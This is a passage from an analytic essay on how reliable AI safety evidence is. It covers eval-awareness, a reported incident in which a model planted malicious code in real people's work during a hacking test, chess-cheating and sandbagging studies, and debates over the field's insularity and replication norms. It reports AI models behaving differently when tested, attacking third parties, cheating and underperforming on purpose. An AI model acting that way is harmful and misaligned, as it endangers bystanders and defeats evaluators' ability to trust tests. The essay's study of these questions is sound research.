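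Other models gave different results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. So a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it overstates or understates the danger.

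Even measuring whether a model suspects it is being tested depends on choices about method. Researchers score a model's ability to tell tests from real use by showing it transcripts of both. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that changing which model wrote the real-use transcripts could change which models ranked as most aware. A question that elicited one model's suspicions well could do little better than chance with another.

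In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the work of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would come to harm. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence whether or not the model claims to think it is in a simulation. This seems wise, because otherwise any failure in a test could be explained away.

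Newer models behaved better in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The models may be better trained, or they may be better at recognizing tests. More results from the same test could not settle the question. Researchers would need to test the models in situations shown to be indistinguishable, to the models, from real use.

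### A small community

If tests leave this much room for judgement, it matters who judges. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They traced it to people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, and in risks to human survival. They examined the online forums and career advice that brought people in, and the forecasts, papers and prize competitions that spread ideas. Much of the money in 2022 came from a fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that year.

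The study is a good account of how the field came to hold its beliefs, and David Bloor would have approved of the question, but it does not show that the beliefs are false. Parts of it are also out of date. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes an academic who calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in university departments, and reports that applications to one leading training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. It also finds that the old ties persist. Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few places, and one donor, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into AI safety since January 2024.

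The sharpest criticism of the field's evidence came from inside a government institute that works on the same risks. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her keepers, who had raised her like a child, recorded the impressive moments and did not ask how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, then recorded every session. Funding for ape-language research dried up after he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

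Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming: anecdotes, missing controls, vague theory and language that credits models with intentions. In a well-known study of deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, which is consistent with the model simply following instructions. In another study, models cheated at chess against a strong program, but the definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might only have been bad ones. But they accepted that OpenAI's o3 was cheating when it tried to rewrite the board, which it did in 74 per cent of its games.

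Summerfield and colleagues' complaint that the scenarios were contrived has since lost some force, because Mythos 5 attacked real people. But the model was carrying out a hacking task set by evaluators, so the incident is better evidence of recklessness than of a secret goal. The comparison with apes also has limits, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, which Terrace could never do with Nim. Summerfield and colleagues also praise the field for sharing its code and data.

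Uuk and colleagues checked the evidence more systematically. Three of them independently rated 19 studies on whether each measured the property it claimed to measure, covered all of that property, and had results that would carry over to real use. No study scored high on the last point. They judged that the evidence made loss of control over AI "weakly plausible", but they were rating the quality of the studies, not estimating the risk. They also found that the evidence weighed slightly against the idea that models understand their own situation. Those studies covered models released up to mid-2025, and newer figures on models that recognise tests count against that finding.

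The lack of outside checks may be the field's most serious weakness. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be anywhere from 0 to 28 per cent, and Navaie coded them alone. The measure is also harsh, because a paper can't cite a replication done after it is published. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

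### Insular and right

Defenders of the field can argue that outsiders would have judged it poorly. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A researcher who waited for their approval would have started years late, like a geologist who waited for colleagues to accept continental drift. Peer review is also a weak filter in this field. Transformer reports that overworked computer science reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT, and that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time new models may have appeared.

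Insiders also saw some of the present difficulties early. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a Cold Takes post by an author convinced that the risk from AI was large, warned that people might be unable to tell whether they had reduced it. A community that only wanted to confirm its fears would have had no reason to publish this warning.

This defence shows that an insular group can be right, but one that is wrong can tell the same story about dismissive outsiders. The difference is whether anyone can correct the group. The forums where safety researchers meet offer faster and more detailed criticism than most journals. But to join the more selective one, the Alignment Forum, people must first win the trust of existing members, which is hard to reconcile with Helen Longino's demand that every point of view get an initial hearing. Bias may also run in both directions. Summerfield and colleagues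 expect worried researchers to see too much scheming. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar at the company than claims about its dangers, though neither source estimates the size of the bias.

Several proposals would make correction easier. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that a test task is a good proxy for the real danger. *Position* (2026), a paper on misalignment research, asks researchers to say whether each claim rests on a model's behaviour, on the function the behaviour serves, or on a known mechanism inside the model that causes the behaviour. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) says researchers should also disclose the values and background beliefs that shaped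 their choice of problem, and warns that a community that mostly cites itself can lose track of where its central claims came from.

The most demanding of the eight principles in Navaie's own code is that any major safety claim should face at least one hostile replication by an independent team. That would catch coding errors and lucky runs. But if the second team reused the first team's planted flaws, its results would be open to the same doubt about whether those flaws resemble real ones. A team that brought a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model had done in real use, would test the claim much more rigorously, but it would need the company's permission to see those records.
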